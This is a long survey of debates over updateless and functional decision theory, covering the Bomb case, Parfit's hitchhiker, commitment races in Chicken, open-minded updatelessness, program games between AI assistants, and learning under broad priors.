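One commenter on MacAskill's post complained that people reason badly about tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes, and proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time. Planning to take Left costs $10 on average and planning to take Right costs $100, so the updateless agent plans to take Left. If it sees the fine, it still takes Left and pays $1,000 when it could have paid $100. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as choosing the bomb does, though it is easier to accept than burning to death.

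MacAskill also tried to show that judging by the prior gives silly advice in ordinary life. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you found that you prefer hummus. He argues that you should choose avocado if you judge by your prior. Demski replied in the comments that the best policy by that prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like. His reply is correct, for the same reason that the updateless blackjack player plays the hand she has. Bomb is different because the predictor responds to what you would do on seeing the bomb.

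### What the simulation saw

MacAskill's description of Bomb does not specify what the agent in the predictor's simulation sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the predictor learns nothing about what you would do on seeing a bomb. A plan to take Right on seeing a bomb then has no effect on the prediction and costs nothing unless she errs, so an updateless agent takes Right and lives. A commenter who pointed this out concluded that the case is a problem for the theory only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

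If the predictor simulated you to make its prediction, you can't be sure that you are not the simulation. Suppose you care only about what happens to the real person. If you expect to take Left, the real Left box will almost never contain a bomb, so if you see one, you are almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left keeps the real box empty. If you expect to take Right, the real person and the simulation both see bombs, so you have about an even chance of being real, and taking Left would be reckless. Whichever box you expect to take, that expectation gives you a reason to take it, just as the agent in the coin case takes $10 because it expects to take $10 when the coin lands the other way.

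The argument for Left also requires the simulation to care about the real person. The same commenter granted that someone who cares only about herself should take Right. If she is a simulation about to end, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left kills her. UDT cannot represent such values, so the commenter accepted that a version of the bomb argument works against UDT as a theory for human beings. Somebody replied that even this person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter answered that this person had not done so, and that it was unclear what to say against her unless her values were somehow mistaken.

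The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious. He is conscious and therefore knows he isn't the simulation.

### "It almost never happens"

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski mainly replied that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. An agent that plans to take Left has trillion-trillion-to-one odds of doing better than an agent that plans to take Right. He wrote that objecting to the first agent because it sometimes meets the bomb is like objecting to a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. Another commenter compared the critics to people who call the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

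These comparisons work well for the moment when the agent settles on its plan, but less well for the moment when it acts. A passenger on a falling plane can no longer get off, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still avoid the harm, more like a passenger at the gate who can see that the plane is on fire. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a theory of rational choice should give good advice in rare situations too.

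The rarity of the case does matter in another way. A commenter thought that anyone who saw the bomb should suspect she was misinformed about the predictor. An updateless agent can allow for this in its prior. If the prior gives one chance in a million that the predictor plants a bomb for everybody, a policy of taking Left carries at least that chance of burning. Taking Left is then the better policy only if *D* is below about $100 million. If *D* is higher, the updateless standard itself favors planning to take Right. So in Bomb, an updateless agent burns itself to death only if it had almost no doubt about a very strange claim about the predictor. The version with the fine doesn't require such confidence.

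Rarity is no defence in another case from Bentham's Bulldog. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if she predicts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. Judged by the prior, you should plan to do so if losing the leg is less than about 99.9% as bad as never waking. Agents who adopt this plan nearly always wake up, so they nearly always face having to cut off a leg to secure something they already have.

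The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which many people would pay. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who reads people well will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 when you get there. Once you are in town, he can't make you pay. Several commenters on MacAskill's post pointed out that paying him violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since you are already safe and know that paying would leave you $1,000 poorer. They took this as evidence against the principle.

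Gauthier's revised test is whether keeping to a plan still leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the plan. The test gives a different result in these cases than in Bomb.

| Case | Result of carrying out the plan | Usual result for an agent that never had the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in town | Alive and $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert |
| The sleeper's leg | Awake, without the leg | Asleep for good |
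| Transparent boxes, both full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Refusing after a blackmail threat | Ruined | Poorer by the sum demanded |
| Bomb | Burned to death | $100 poorer |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $100 poorer | No loss |

The first three agents can say that their plan has left them better off, while the other three can't, although their plans were just as good ex ante. Guaranteed Payoffs forbids all six sacrifices, so someone who would pay the driver has to reject that principle, but she can still take Right in Bomb. As with Gauthier's farmer, though, this has drawbacks. A blackmailer who knows that she will give in once refusing stops being worthwhile has good reason to threaten her. The predictor in Bomb will also foresee that she takes Right, so she will almost always have to pay $100.

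### Which average?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by claiming that agents who follow it get more utility in fair problems. Schwarz answers with a scenario called Newcomb's Revenge in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). A demon works out what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She puts a million dollars in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one. The transparent box holds $1,000. You may then take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Everybody takes both. Agents disposed to take one box in the ordinary problem leave with $1,000, while those disposed to take two leave with $1,001,000.

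Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original. In each case, somebody rewards a disposition, and without knowing more about the world we can't say which reward an agent is more likely to encounter.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that an FDT agent does badly in the Revenge only because the simulated agent believes it is playing the ordinary game. An agent that knew the Revenge was the real game would have taken two boxes in the simulation as well. The essay also argues that every problem that deceives the simulation has a mirror image. In "Newcomb's Apology", the million goes to those who would take one box in the ordinary problem, so an FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and a CDT agent gets $1,000. If the Revenge and the Apology carry equal weight, they cancel out, leaving only problems without deception as grounds for choosing between the theories.

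Equal weight is an assumption, but real life may favour the defenders. A commenter on Schwarz's post observed that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so it is unclear how often they face a true Newcomb problem.

Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT the right theory of choice. In a 2019 exchange under his critique, he instead proposed comparing how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

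The two tests give very different results in Bomb. Out of 10²⁴ agents who plan to take Left, about one burns to death and the rest save $100 each. But among the agents who see a bomb, everyone who takes Left burns to death and everyone who takes Right loses $100. Defenders of FDT average over the first group, while critics average over the second. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows which group should guide an agent that already knows it is in the second.

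### Separate verdicts on acts and dispositions

MacAskill thinks the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" confuses what makes an act right with the procedure an agent should use to choose. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you may play better by following rules such as not bringing your queen out too early. CDT and EDT evaluate acts, so if FDT describes the best procedure to build into an agent, it isn't their rival. It isn't obviously the best procedure either. The best one would rely heavily on rules of thumb and would depend on the situations the agent was likely to face, since following FDT would go badly in a world that burned its followers at the stake.

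MacAskill proposes what he calls global expected utility theory, which applies to everything, so that the right act, character, rule or disposition is the one that maximises expected utility. In its causal version, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what sort of person you are. Similarly, paying a blackmailer is the right act, although the right disposition is to be someone who wouldn't pay. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for this because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, whereas he thinks the act is irrational and the disposition behind it is rational.

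The global view accounts for both intuitions about Bomb, that it would have been good to be someone who takes Left and that taking Left now is still a terrible idea. Demski objected that the things to evaluate could include the output of the agent's algorithm on a given input. By causal standards, changing that output would change what the predictor's simulation did, so the right output in Bomb is "Left", even though the right act is to take Right. The agent cannot output "Left" and take Right, so she still needs to know which verdict to follow. A defender of the global view can say that someone wondering what to *do* is asking about acts. That gives a clear answer, but it means the favourable verdict on the disposition no longer guides the agent once she sees the bomb.

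The global view also gives up some of the benefits of updateless choice. Schmied (2026) points out in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that the global view evaluates dispositions by the agent's current beliefs. If an agent meets Omega without warning, after a deterministic coin has landed tails, global CDT gives her no reason to become a person who pays, unless she had already acquired that disposition for some other reason.

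By this stage, the two sides agree that it is better to be someone who pays the driver, and that anyone who could bind herself to pay should do so. Part of the remaining argument is about what to call "rational", but the sides also disagree about which box the agent facing the bomb should take.

Even someone who finds paying the driver sensible loses something by rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs, because the principle protects an agent from sacrifices that it knows will bring it nothing. Without the principle, whether an agent makes such sacrifices depends on its prior. An agent whose prior gave too much weight to a being who rewards people willing to burn could take Left for the sake of that being's favour, even after learning that no such being existed.

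### Keeping faith with one's past self

Schmied suggests that defenders should stop presenting this behaviour as part of a theory of rational choice. They could attribute it to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, and call the study of that consideration "commitment theory". Decision theory would deal with which acts are rational, and commitment theory with how an agent should bind its future selves to act irrationally.

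The proposal starts from the undisputed point that an agent should commit to refusing a predictive blackmailer if it can do so before he makes his prediction. Schmied generalises this into a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The resulting recommendations are the same as FDT's. An agent who has made the commitment pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer. In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, the agent weeps and reaches for the Right box, but finds that he can't betray himself and takes Left.

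Its advantage is that someone who thinks taking Left is irrational can accept most of it. She can agree that the commitment makes sense by CDT's standards, at least for predictions made after she commits, without believing that her choice controls the past or that other versions of her exist. It also makes the agent's behaviour easier to understand, because people sometimes keep promises to themselves even when this leaves them worse off.

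Whether the objection disappears depends on how firmly the agent has bound itself. If it has become the kind of automaton Schwarz describes, it makes no choice that could be criticised as irrational, and a causal decision theorist can accept this. But if it can still take the other box, it needs a reason not to, and the critics have already rejected the reason Meacham's cohesive agent gave, which is that it would have wanted to commit to this choice.

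People seem to be in the second position. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* observed that someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide tomorrow whether to wash them, and can treat the resolution as advice from someone else. Schmied thinks it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the great commitment when her life was at stake.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys philosophers' arguments that a rational agent can be resolute without being an automaton. Some hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, but this is hard to defend when the agent has just seen a bomb in the box. Others use Gauthier's argument that it can be rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against one's present preferences, but Gauthier declined to extend this argument to disasters that the agent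 can see coming.

Dai objected to the reframing from the opposite side. Commenting on Schmied's post, he wrote that the meaning of "rational" was worth fighting for, and that it made no sense to settle for making our future selves irrational before ruling out a theory on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that one could speak of two facets of rationality. This keeps the word but brings back the conflict. In Bomb, Left is rational under one facet and Right under the other, so the agent needs a way to choose between them.

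Schmied offers commitment theory mainly to start the conversation, and doesn't think it works as a complete account. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and defends them. He had earlier told a commenter that in Bomb, such a commitment would mean that what the agent sees is, in some sense, almost certainly not real, but MacAskill's objection is about the agent for whom it is real.

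## Early commitment and conflict between agents, since 2019

The predictor in Bomb is long dead and has no goals, but most people who try to predict us have goals and make plans of their own. Refusing every threat works well against a blackmailer who backs off when he foresees a refusal, but badly against one who has resolved never to back off, perhaps because he expected everyone else to give in.

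### The race to commit

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either dare (keep going) or swerve. Suppose the payoffs to each driver are as follows:

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| You dare | 0 | −10 |

A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver now has to choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves and she gets 0.

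Kokotajlo discusses agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He describes them as bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. The first of two such agents to commit can therefore control the other, so each wants to commit as early as possible.

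An agent counts as committing second if, by the time it chooses, it has learned of the other's commitment or worked out what it will be, even if the other has not yet made it. A driver who thinks hard about her opponent may swerve because she foresees that he will throw out his steering wheel. She would have done better to commit before thinking about him.

An updateless driver in a game of Chicken doesn't need to throw away her steering wheel to commit herself. She chooses her policy by her prior, and if the best policy is to drive straight whatever she sees, she will do so even after seeing the other driver throw his wheel away. An opponent who knows this gains nothing by throwing his away. This is why Kokotajlo writes that "going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". An agent has to think for some time before it can make sensible commitments, and nobody has found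 a rule for when to stop thinking. In a commitment race, the agent also has a reason to stop sooner, because a rival might commit first.

Early commitment goes badly when both drivers do it. Suppose each must decide whether to commit before learning anything about the other, and she thinks there is a probability *q* that he has already committed. If she commits, she gets −10 when he has committed and 0 when he hasn't, which averages −10*q*. If she waits, she gets −1 when he has committed and, we can suppose, −0.5 when he hasn't, because both swerve. Committing is better on average when *q* is below 1/19, or about 5%. If each driver thinks there is a 2% chance that the other has committed, both commit and get −10.

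Each driver made a good bet by her own prior, but that prior was badly wrong about her actual opponent. Two drivers who knew they were running the same program could avoid this outcome, because each would see that committing meant a crash. Drivers who reason differently can't be sure of avoiding it.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

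For example, suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because each then gets two thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the second solution and B to the first, they demand 117 units between them. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and has already committed to fighting over it.

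Kokotajlo argues that agents' intelligence may not prevent this, because all of them would gain if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less. To the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, he answers that software could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, and could prove this to others more easily than people can. He adds that people do make brutal threats and get into costly fights, especially where there is no government.

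He does not claim to be certain the problem is serious. But when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

### An opponent who never swerves

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study a simpler game in which only one side predicts. The predictor moves first. He predicts Alice's policy perfectly and dares or swerves, whichever is his best response to it. Alice sees his move before she makes hers. Her payoffs are 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash.

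If Alice updates, she will swerve whenever she sees the predictor dare, since swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. The predictor knows this, so he dares, and she gets −1. If Alice is updateless, she compares policies and chooses to dare no matter what he does. He foresees that daring would cause a crash, so he swerves, and she gets 0 without having to crash.

Macé and colleagues then add a second type of predictor, whom they call crazy because he dares whatever Alice's policy is. Let *p* be Alice's prior probability that she is facing him. A policy of always daring gets 0 against the normal predictor and −10 against the crazy one, so its expected value is −10*p*. A policy of swerving when he dares gets −1 against both. The updateless Alice therefore dares whenever *p* is below 1/10. Suppose it is 5%:

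| Alice's policy | Normal predictor (95%) | Crazy predictor (5%) | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In one game out of twenty, Alice sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she knows this one is crazy and will not get out of her way. She dares even though she knows she will lose 10 if she dares and 1 if she swerves, and they crash.

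This is the same kind of sacrifice as taking the box with the bomb in it, but it is too common to dismiss as a one-in-a-trillion-trillion event. The defence is also the same, that the policy loses less on average. Over a hundred games, the updateless Alice can expect five crashes and a total loss of 50, while an Alice who updates loses 1 every time, or 100 in total.

"Crazy" opponents are more common than the word suggests. Macé and colleagues include anyone who dares by mistake or because he wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. An opponent who committed to daring before he knew anything about her would also be crazy in this sense, as would another updateless agent whose prior led it to dare whatever happened. Alice's estimate of *p* therefore has to include the chance that her opponent is an agent much like her.

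If the loss from a crash is *C* instead of 10, always daring is the better policy only when *p* is below 1/*C*. When the crash is a war a thousand times as bad as backing down, a one-in-500 chance of an unyielding opponent is enough to make an updateless agent back down. The agent's expected loss from crashes, calculated from its prior, is therefore never greater than its loss from always giving way.

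That guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is. If Alice thinks 5% of predictors are crazy and the real figure is 30%, she crashes often and loses 3 per game on average when she could have lost 1. If 5% were correct, her policy would do well overall despite the crashes.

### Possibilities that the prior left out

Alice's prior might also leave out the crazy predictor, because it has never occurred to her that anyone would dare regardless of what she did. By her prior, a policy of always daring is certain to get her 0. When the predictor dares, she thinks of the possibility for the first time, which Macé and colleagues call awareness growth. They worry that a race to commit could push early AI systems into fixing their policies while still unaware of important possibilities, such as ideas of fairness that the other side might hold.

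A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. It never disagrees with its earlier self, but it may be following a plan it wouldn't have made if it had understood the situation. If it discovers a rule that makes its planned move impossible, it can no longer use the plan to decide what to do.

When an open-minded updateless agent discovers a possibility it hadn't considered, it forms a new prior that includes it. This prior uses the probabilities the agent now thinks it should have assigned at the outset. The agent then reconsiders its policy. Updating would make Alice certain that the predictor is crazy, because she has just seen behaviour that she would expect only from a crazy predictor. Instead, she asks how likely she should have thought it that he was crazy before the game began. If the answer is 5%, she still dares and crashes. Open-mindedness corrects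 an incomplete prior, but it doesn't stop an agent from knowingly harming itself when the completed prior favours the plan.

If the answer is 60%, always daring had an expected value of −6 from the start and swerving had −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this way of responding ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness. Whenever the agent's awareness grows, it switches to the policy that is best under its new prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

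The result depends on whether Alice arrives at 5% or 60%, and the theory takes that probability as given. Under a popular principle called reverse Bayesianism, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same, but the principle doesn't determine the probability of the new one, which is the only number Alice needs. An agent that divides probability equally among the possibilities would give the new one 50%. A more realistic approach would be to ask where such opponents might come from, for example whether evolution could produce creatures that prefer a crash to giving way.

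Open-mindedness also lets the normal predictor exploit Alice. He can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and then swerve, so he dares. She can't tell that he isn't crazy, so she swerves and gets −1 when she could have had 0.

To prevent this, Macé and colleagues define an unexploitable version of open-mindedness. It works like the ex ante optimal version unless revising the policy would let an adversary profit by making the agent aware of something. In that case, the agent keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before its awareness grew. For Alice, that means daring. With a revised prior of 60% for the crazy type, the two versions compare as follows:

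| Version | What Alice does once she has thought of crazy predictors | Facing the normal type | Facing the crazy type | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | Dares | 0 | −10 | −6 |

No agent can have both properties in this game. Alice has to dare or swerve. If she dares, she follows a policy that is worse by her own revised prior. If she swerves, the normal predictor can profit from frightening her. An agent might have both in other games, but no rule can guarantee both in every game.

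Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. An agent that refuses to be exploited considers only its result against the normal predictor, and the same refusal that succeeds there makes it crash into the crazy one. If Alice had been aware of both types from the beginning and had thought the crazy type 60% likely, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited her then too. So if she accepts her new prior, she should accept being exploited as part of the best policy available.

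In a discussion of the proposal, Kokotajlo objected that this brings the race back. An agent could do something outrageous to make others aware that such agents exist. The others would revise their priors, conclude that they should have planned to give in all along, and give in. Agents would then race to be the first to do something outrageous. A defender replied that an agent can gain this way only by making another agent aware of something the other would have wanted to consider from the start.

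The reply works if the agent assigns the probability it should have assigned beforehand. Someone facing a threat she had never imagined may find it hard to judge how likely such threats would have seemed an hour ago. If the shock makes her overestimate that likelihood, the threat has changed her policy in the way updatelessness was supposed to prevent. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a reconstructed prior would be harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, but he doubted that this solved the whole problem.

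### Different priors and incompatible demands

Martín Soto wrote his 2024 essay partly in response to people who assume that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflict by being updateless. He argues that updatelessness could make conflict more likely. An agent that lets its move depend on its opponent's move gives the opponent some control over what it does, while an agent that doesn't may face an opponent who won't yield. Which risk is worse depends on the opponent, and an updateless agent judges its opponent by its prior. If two agents begin with different priors, each may expect the other to yield, and both may adopt policies of never yielding.

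Being able to read each other's code would not necessarily help agents avoid conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show this with an example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each side submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a time slot. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get a payoff of 0.

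| Slot both programs choose | Payoff to side 1 | Payoff to side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Side 1 could submit a stubborn program that always chooses slot 1. It might expect side 2 to submit a program that chooses slot 2 unless its opponent is exactly this stubborn program, in which case it chooses slot 1. That would be a sensible program for side 2 because it keeps choosing slot 2 against opponents that might yield, while avoiding a clash with one that won't. Suppose side 1 assigns probability *y* to side 2 having submitted the sensible program, and the only alternative is a program that always chooses slot 2. The stubborn program then gives side 1 an expected payoff of 3*y*. Side 1 can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always choosing slot 2, so it should submit the stubborn program if *y* is above one third.

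Side 2 can reason in the same way. If both do, their programs choose slots 1 and 2, the sides don't meet, and both get 0. Each side made the best choice given its own beliefs. The programs could read each other perfectly, but neither had instructions to act on what it read.

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent can learn freely. He reasoned that information shouldn't be able to harm a rational agent unless some perverse agent punishes it for having the information. Such a punisher would give up something of value to carry out the punishment, and shouldn't be able to profit from it.

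Soto answered that no rule for choosing which discoveries to act on is right for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors may clash. He compared this to a negotiation between parties with different notions of fairness. He shared the intuition that agents should choose by the ex ante view, but thought that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would be stuck with bad priors and would fail to coordinate.

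The assistants' meeting supports Soto on this point. Neither stubborn program is perverse. Side 1 didn't write its program to punish anybody, and it would have profited if side 2 had been as accommodating as side 1 expected. By the time side 1's stubbornness hurts both sides, side 1 can no longer change the program.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Becoming smarter makes it easier for a player to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share. For Yudkowsky to be right, their ability to coordinate would have to improve faster than their ability to get a larger share.

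### Making stubbornness unprofitable

Yudkowsky has proposed a way of dealing with opponents who commit to unfair demands. Suppose two people must divide $10 or get nothing, you think $5 each is fair, and the other person has committed to demanding $6. You would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for $5. If he had demanded $9, you would accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time. He gains nothing by committing first, and you still reach a deal more often than not.

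The same idea improves on Alice's policy in Chicken. Suppose the normal predictor's payoffs mirror hers, and he can foresee how likely she is to dare but not what she will do. If she dares 11% of the time when she sees him dare, he loses 1.1 on average by daring and only 1 by swerving, so he swerves. Against the crazy type, she now loses 0.11 × 10 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.99 on average, instead of 10. When 5% of predictors are crazy, the randomised policy has an expected value of about −0.1, compared with −0.5 for always daring.

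An updateless Alice who can randomise would therefore knowingly drive into a crash in only about one in nine of her meetings with the crazy type. Randomising makes the policy far less alarming, but it doesn't remove the conflict between being ex ante optimal and being unexploitable. Once the probability of the crazy type is a little over one half, always swerving is again the best policy, and the normal predictor can again exploit it.

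Randomising is also less appealing when the other side isn't choosing its demand strategically. If the person who demands $6 sincerely believes that $6 is fair, or fixed his demand before he knew anything about you, your refusals won't deter him, and the two of you will still lose the whole $10 about one time in six. That is much better than a guaranteed war, but the expected loss grows the more your ideas of fairness differ.

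Dai has said that he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about this one game into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that some basic difficulty remained. He had described properties he thought a solution must have but had not derived one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is fair. Each side keeps its original program but wraps it in a second one that can renegotiate. The wrapped programs first work out what the originals would do. If the result would be wasteful and both wrapped programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as the originals would have. In the scheduling example, if neither original program would compromise and the two sides would miss the meeting, both wrapped programs could propose slot 3 instead, and each side would get 1 rather than 0.

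DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side can agree to renegotiate up to a particular point without weakening its bargaining position. At that point, each side gets the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other. In the scheduling example, that point is a payoff of 1 each, which is what each side would have got by giving in completely.

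The main assumption is that nobody will punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. The result also applies only to agents that can reliably read each other's code. It guarantees two stubborn agents only that each will do at least as well as if she had conceded. That guarantee matters a great deal when the alternative is a war, but the agents still don't share the gains that a better agreement would have brought.

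Simpler solutions have proved hard to defend. The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist others' influence by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He then claimed only that, if both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly, his method could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

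### Outscored by a minority

Updateless agents can also do badly against opponents who make no threats. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a mixed population in which a few unidentified CDT agents outscore a UDT majority in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Their advantage grows as the score for defecting against a cooperator rises. Suppose UDT agents again make up 90% of the population, and each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

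| | Against a UDT agent (90%) | Against a CDT agent (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent, cooperating | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| CDT agent, defecting | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |

The UDT agents still cooperate, because if they all defected, everyone would get 1. With these payoffs, they cooperate as long as they make up more than a third of the population.

The best they can get is 2.7, so they are not acting against their own interests. A UDT agent also would not expect to gain from turning itself into a CDT agent. Dai points out that it would expect the other UDT agents to reason the same way and do the same, after which everybody would defect.

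One commenter thought the result had more to do with the sizes of the groups than with their decision theories. Suppose two groups can each coordinate internally, and each cares only about its own average payoff. The larger group should cooperate, because its members mostly play each other, while the smaller one should defect, because doing so hardly affects how its own members are treated. With the payoffs above, a coordinated group making up 10% of the population would get 4.6 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

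Dai replied that the case is not symmetrical, because a few UDT agents among many CDT agents would get no such advantage. That is true, but it doesn't refute the commenter's explanation, because a CDT majority never cooperates and so leaves a minority of any kind with nothing to exploit. Dai also objected to describing UDT agents as though they cared about one another, since they would exploit each other too if they could do it without consequences.

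The gap matters more if groups that score higher grow faster. Suppose each type's numbers in the next generation are proportional to its total score in this one. The UDT agents' share then falls from 90% to 84%, 75%, 63%, 48% and finally 31%. At 31%, the UDT agents do better by defecting, so everyone defects and scores 1. Another commenter argued that UDT agents would foresee this and defect from the start if they cared enough about keeping the CDT agents from taking over. But then the scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would not cover everything the agents cared about.

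Yudkowsky had considered a different defence in 2009, when Dai described an early version of the puzzle. In it, you design an AI to play against two existing AIs that follow timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor of FDT. The two AIs read your program's code in advance. Two of the three players are then paired at random, and neither knows which opponent it faces. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, the two AIs still do better by cooperating, which gets them 2.5 on average, than by defecting, which gets them 1. Your program defects and gets 6, while a program like theirs would have got 5.

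Yudkowsky suggested that the two AIs might instead defect whenever someone submits a CDT program. You would then get 1 for submitting one, so you would submit a cooperator, and everybody would get 5. But a commenter pointed out that CDT agents might come from a process that doesn't respond to incentives, such as random mutation. Threatening such a process is like daring against the crazy predictor. If *p* is the chance that the submission comes from such a source, and the source always produces CDT programs, the threat is worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p* to each of the AIs. That is better than 2.5 only when *p* is below 62.5%. The designer could also try to commit to CDT before the AIs settled on their threat. Yudkowsky considered who acts first in such negotiations an open problem.

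## Whether an updateless agent can learn, since 2024

Updateless drivers who crash and negotiators who never reach a deal usually had wrong priors about each other. People correct such mistakes by looking at the evidence. An updateless agent can look at the evidence too, but it keeps ranking policies by its prior however much it has seen, so critics argue that it never corrects for a bad prior. This objection is more serious than the bomb in the box, because an agent whose prior includes a predictor can go wrong without ever meeting one.

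### Paying every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a case in which an agent has paid Omega $100 after a coin landed tails. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss and says it will ask every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

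An agent that follows UDT pays every time. It still uses its prior, which gives the coin an even chance of heads, so the hundredth payment is as good a bet as the first. Under that prior, a policy of paying for a hundred weeks has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000. But the agent has known since the first week that it lost the coin flip, and Demski expects many readers to feel more foolish with each payment. Readers who don't may feel that way if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

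If Omega tossed a new coin each week, a hundred weeks of paying would have the same ex ante value, but the agent would win about half the tosses and actually end up with about $495,000. Demski wants an agent that learns to pay in that game. He is much less sure that it should go on paying for a single toss.

Dai saw nothing wrong with paying every week. Another commenter thought the case was no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Demski came to accept that his example persuades only people who already share his worry. The commenters have a point, because the prior was accurate about the coin and the agent knows how the coin landed. Its weekly payments are the same sacrifice as in a single mugging, made in instalments, so they are no evidence that it can't learn.

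### Lizard World

Demski's better argument concerns where the prior comes from. In puzzles about Omega, the agent usually starts with a prior that matches the puzzle's description. A real agent would have to discover that Omega exists, tells the truth and predicts well, so it needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to a great many possible worlds. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and roughly halves a world's probability for each extra bit in its program.

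An updateful agent with a broad prior needs only enough evidence to become confident about its situation. An updateless agent also needs its prior to contain nothing else that would sway its choice, and Demski thinks a broad prior is unlikely to meet this condition. He imagines a prior that gives even odds to Earth and to Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would, which includes refusing to pay Omega on Earth. If their reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay in the puzzle that made UDT attractive, even though it can see that it is not in Lizard World.

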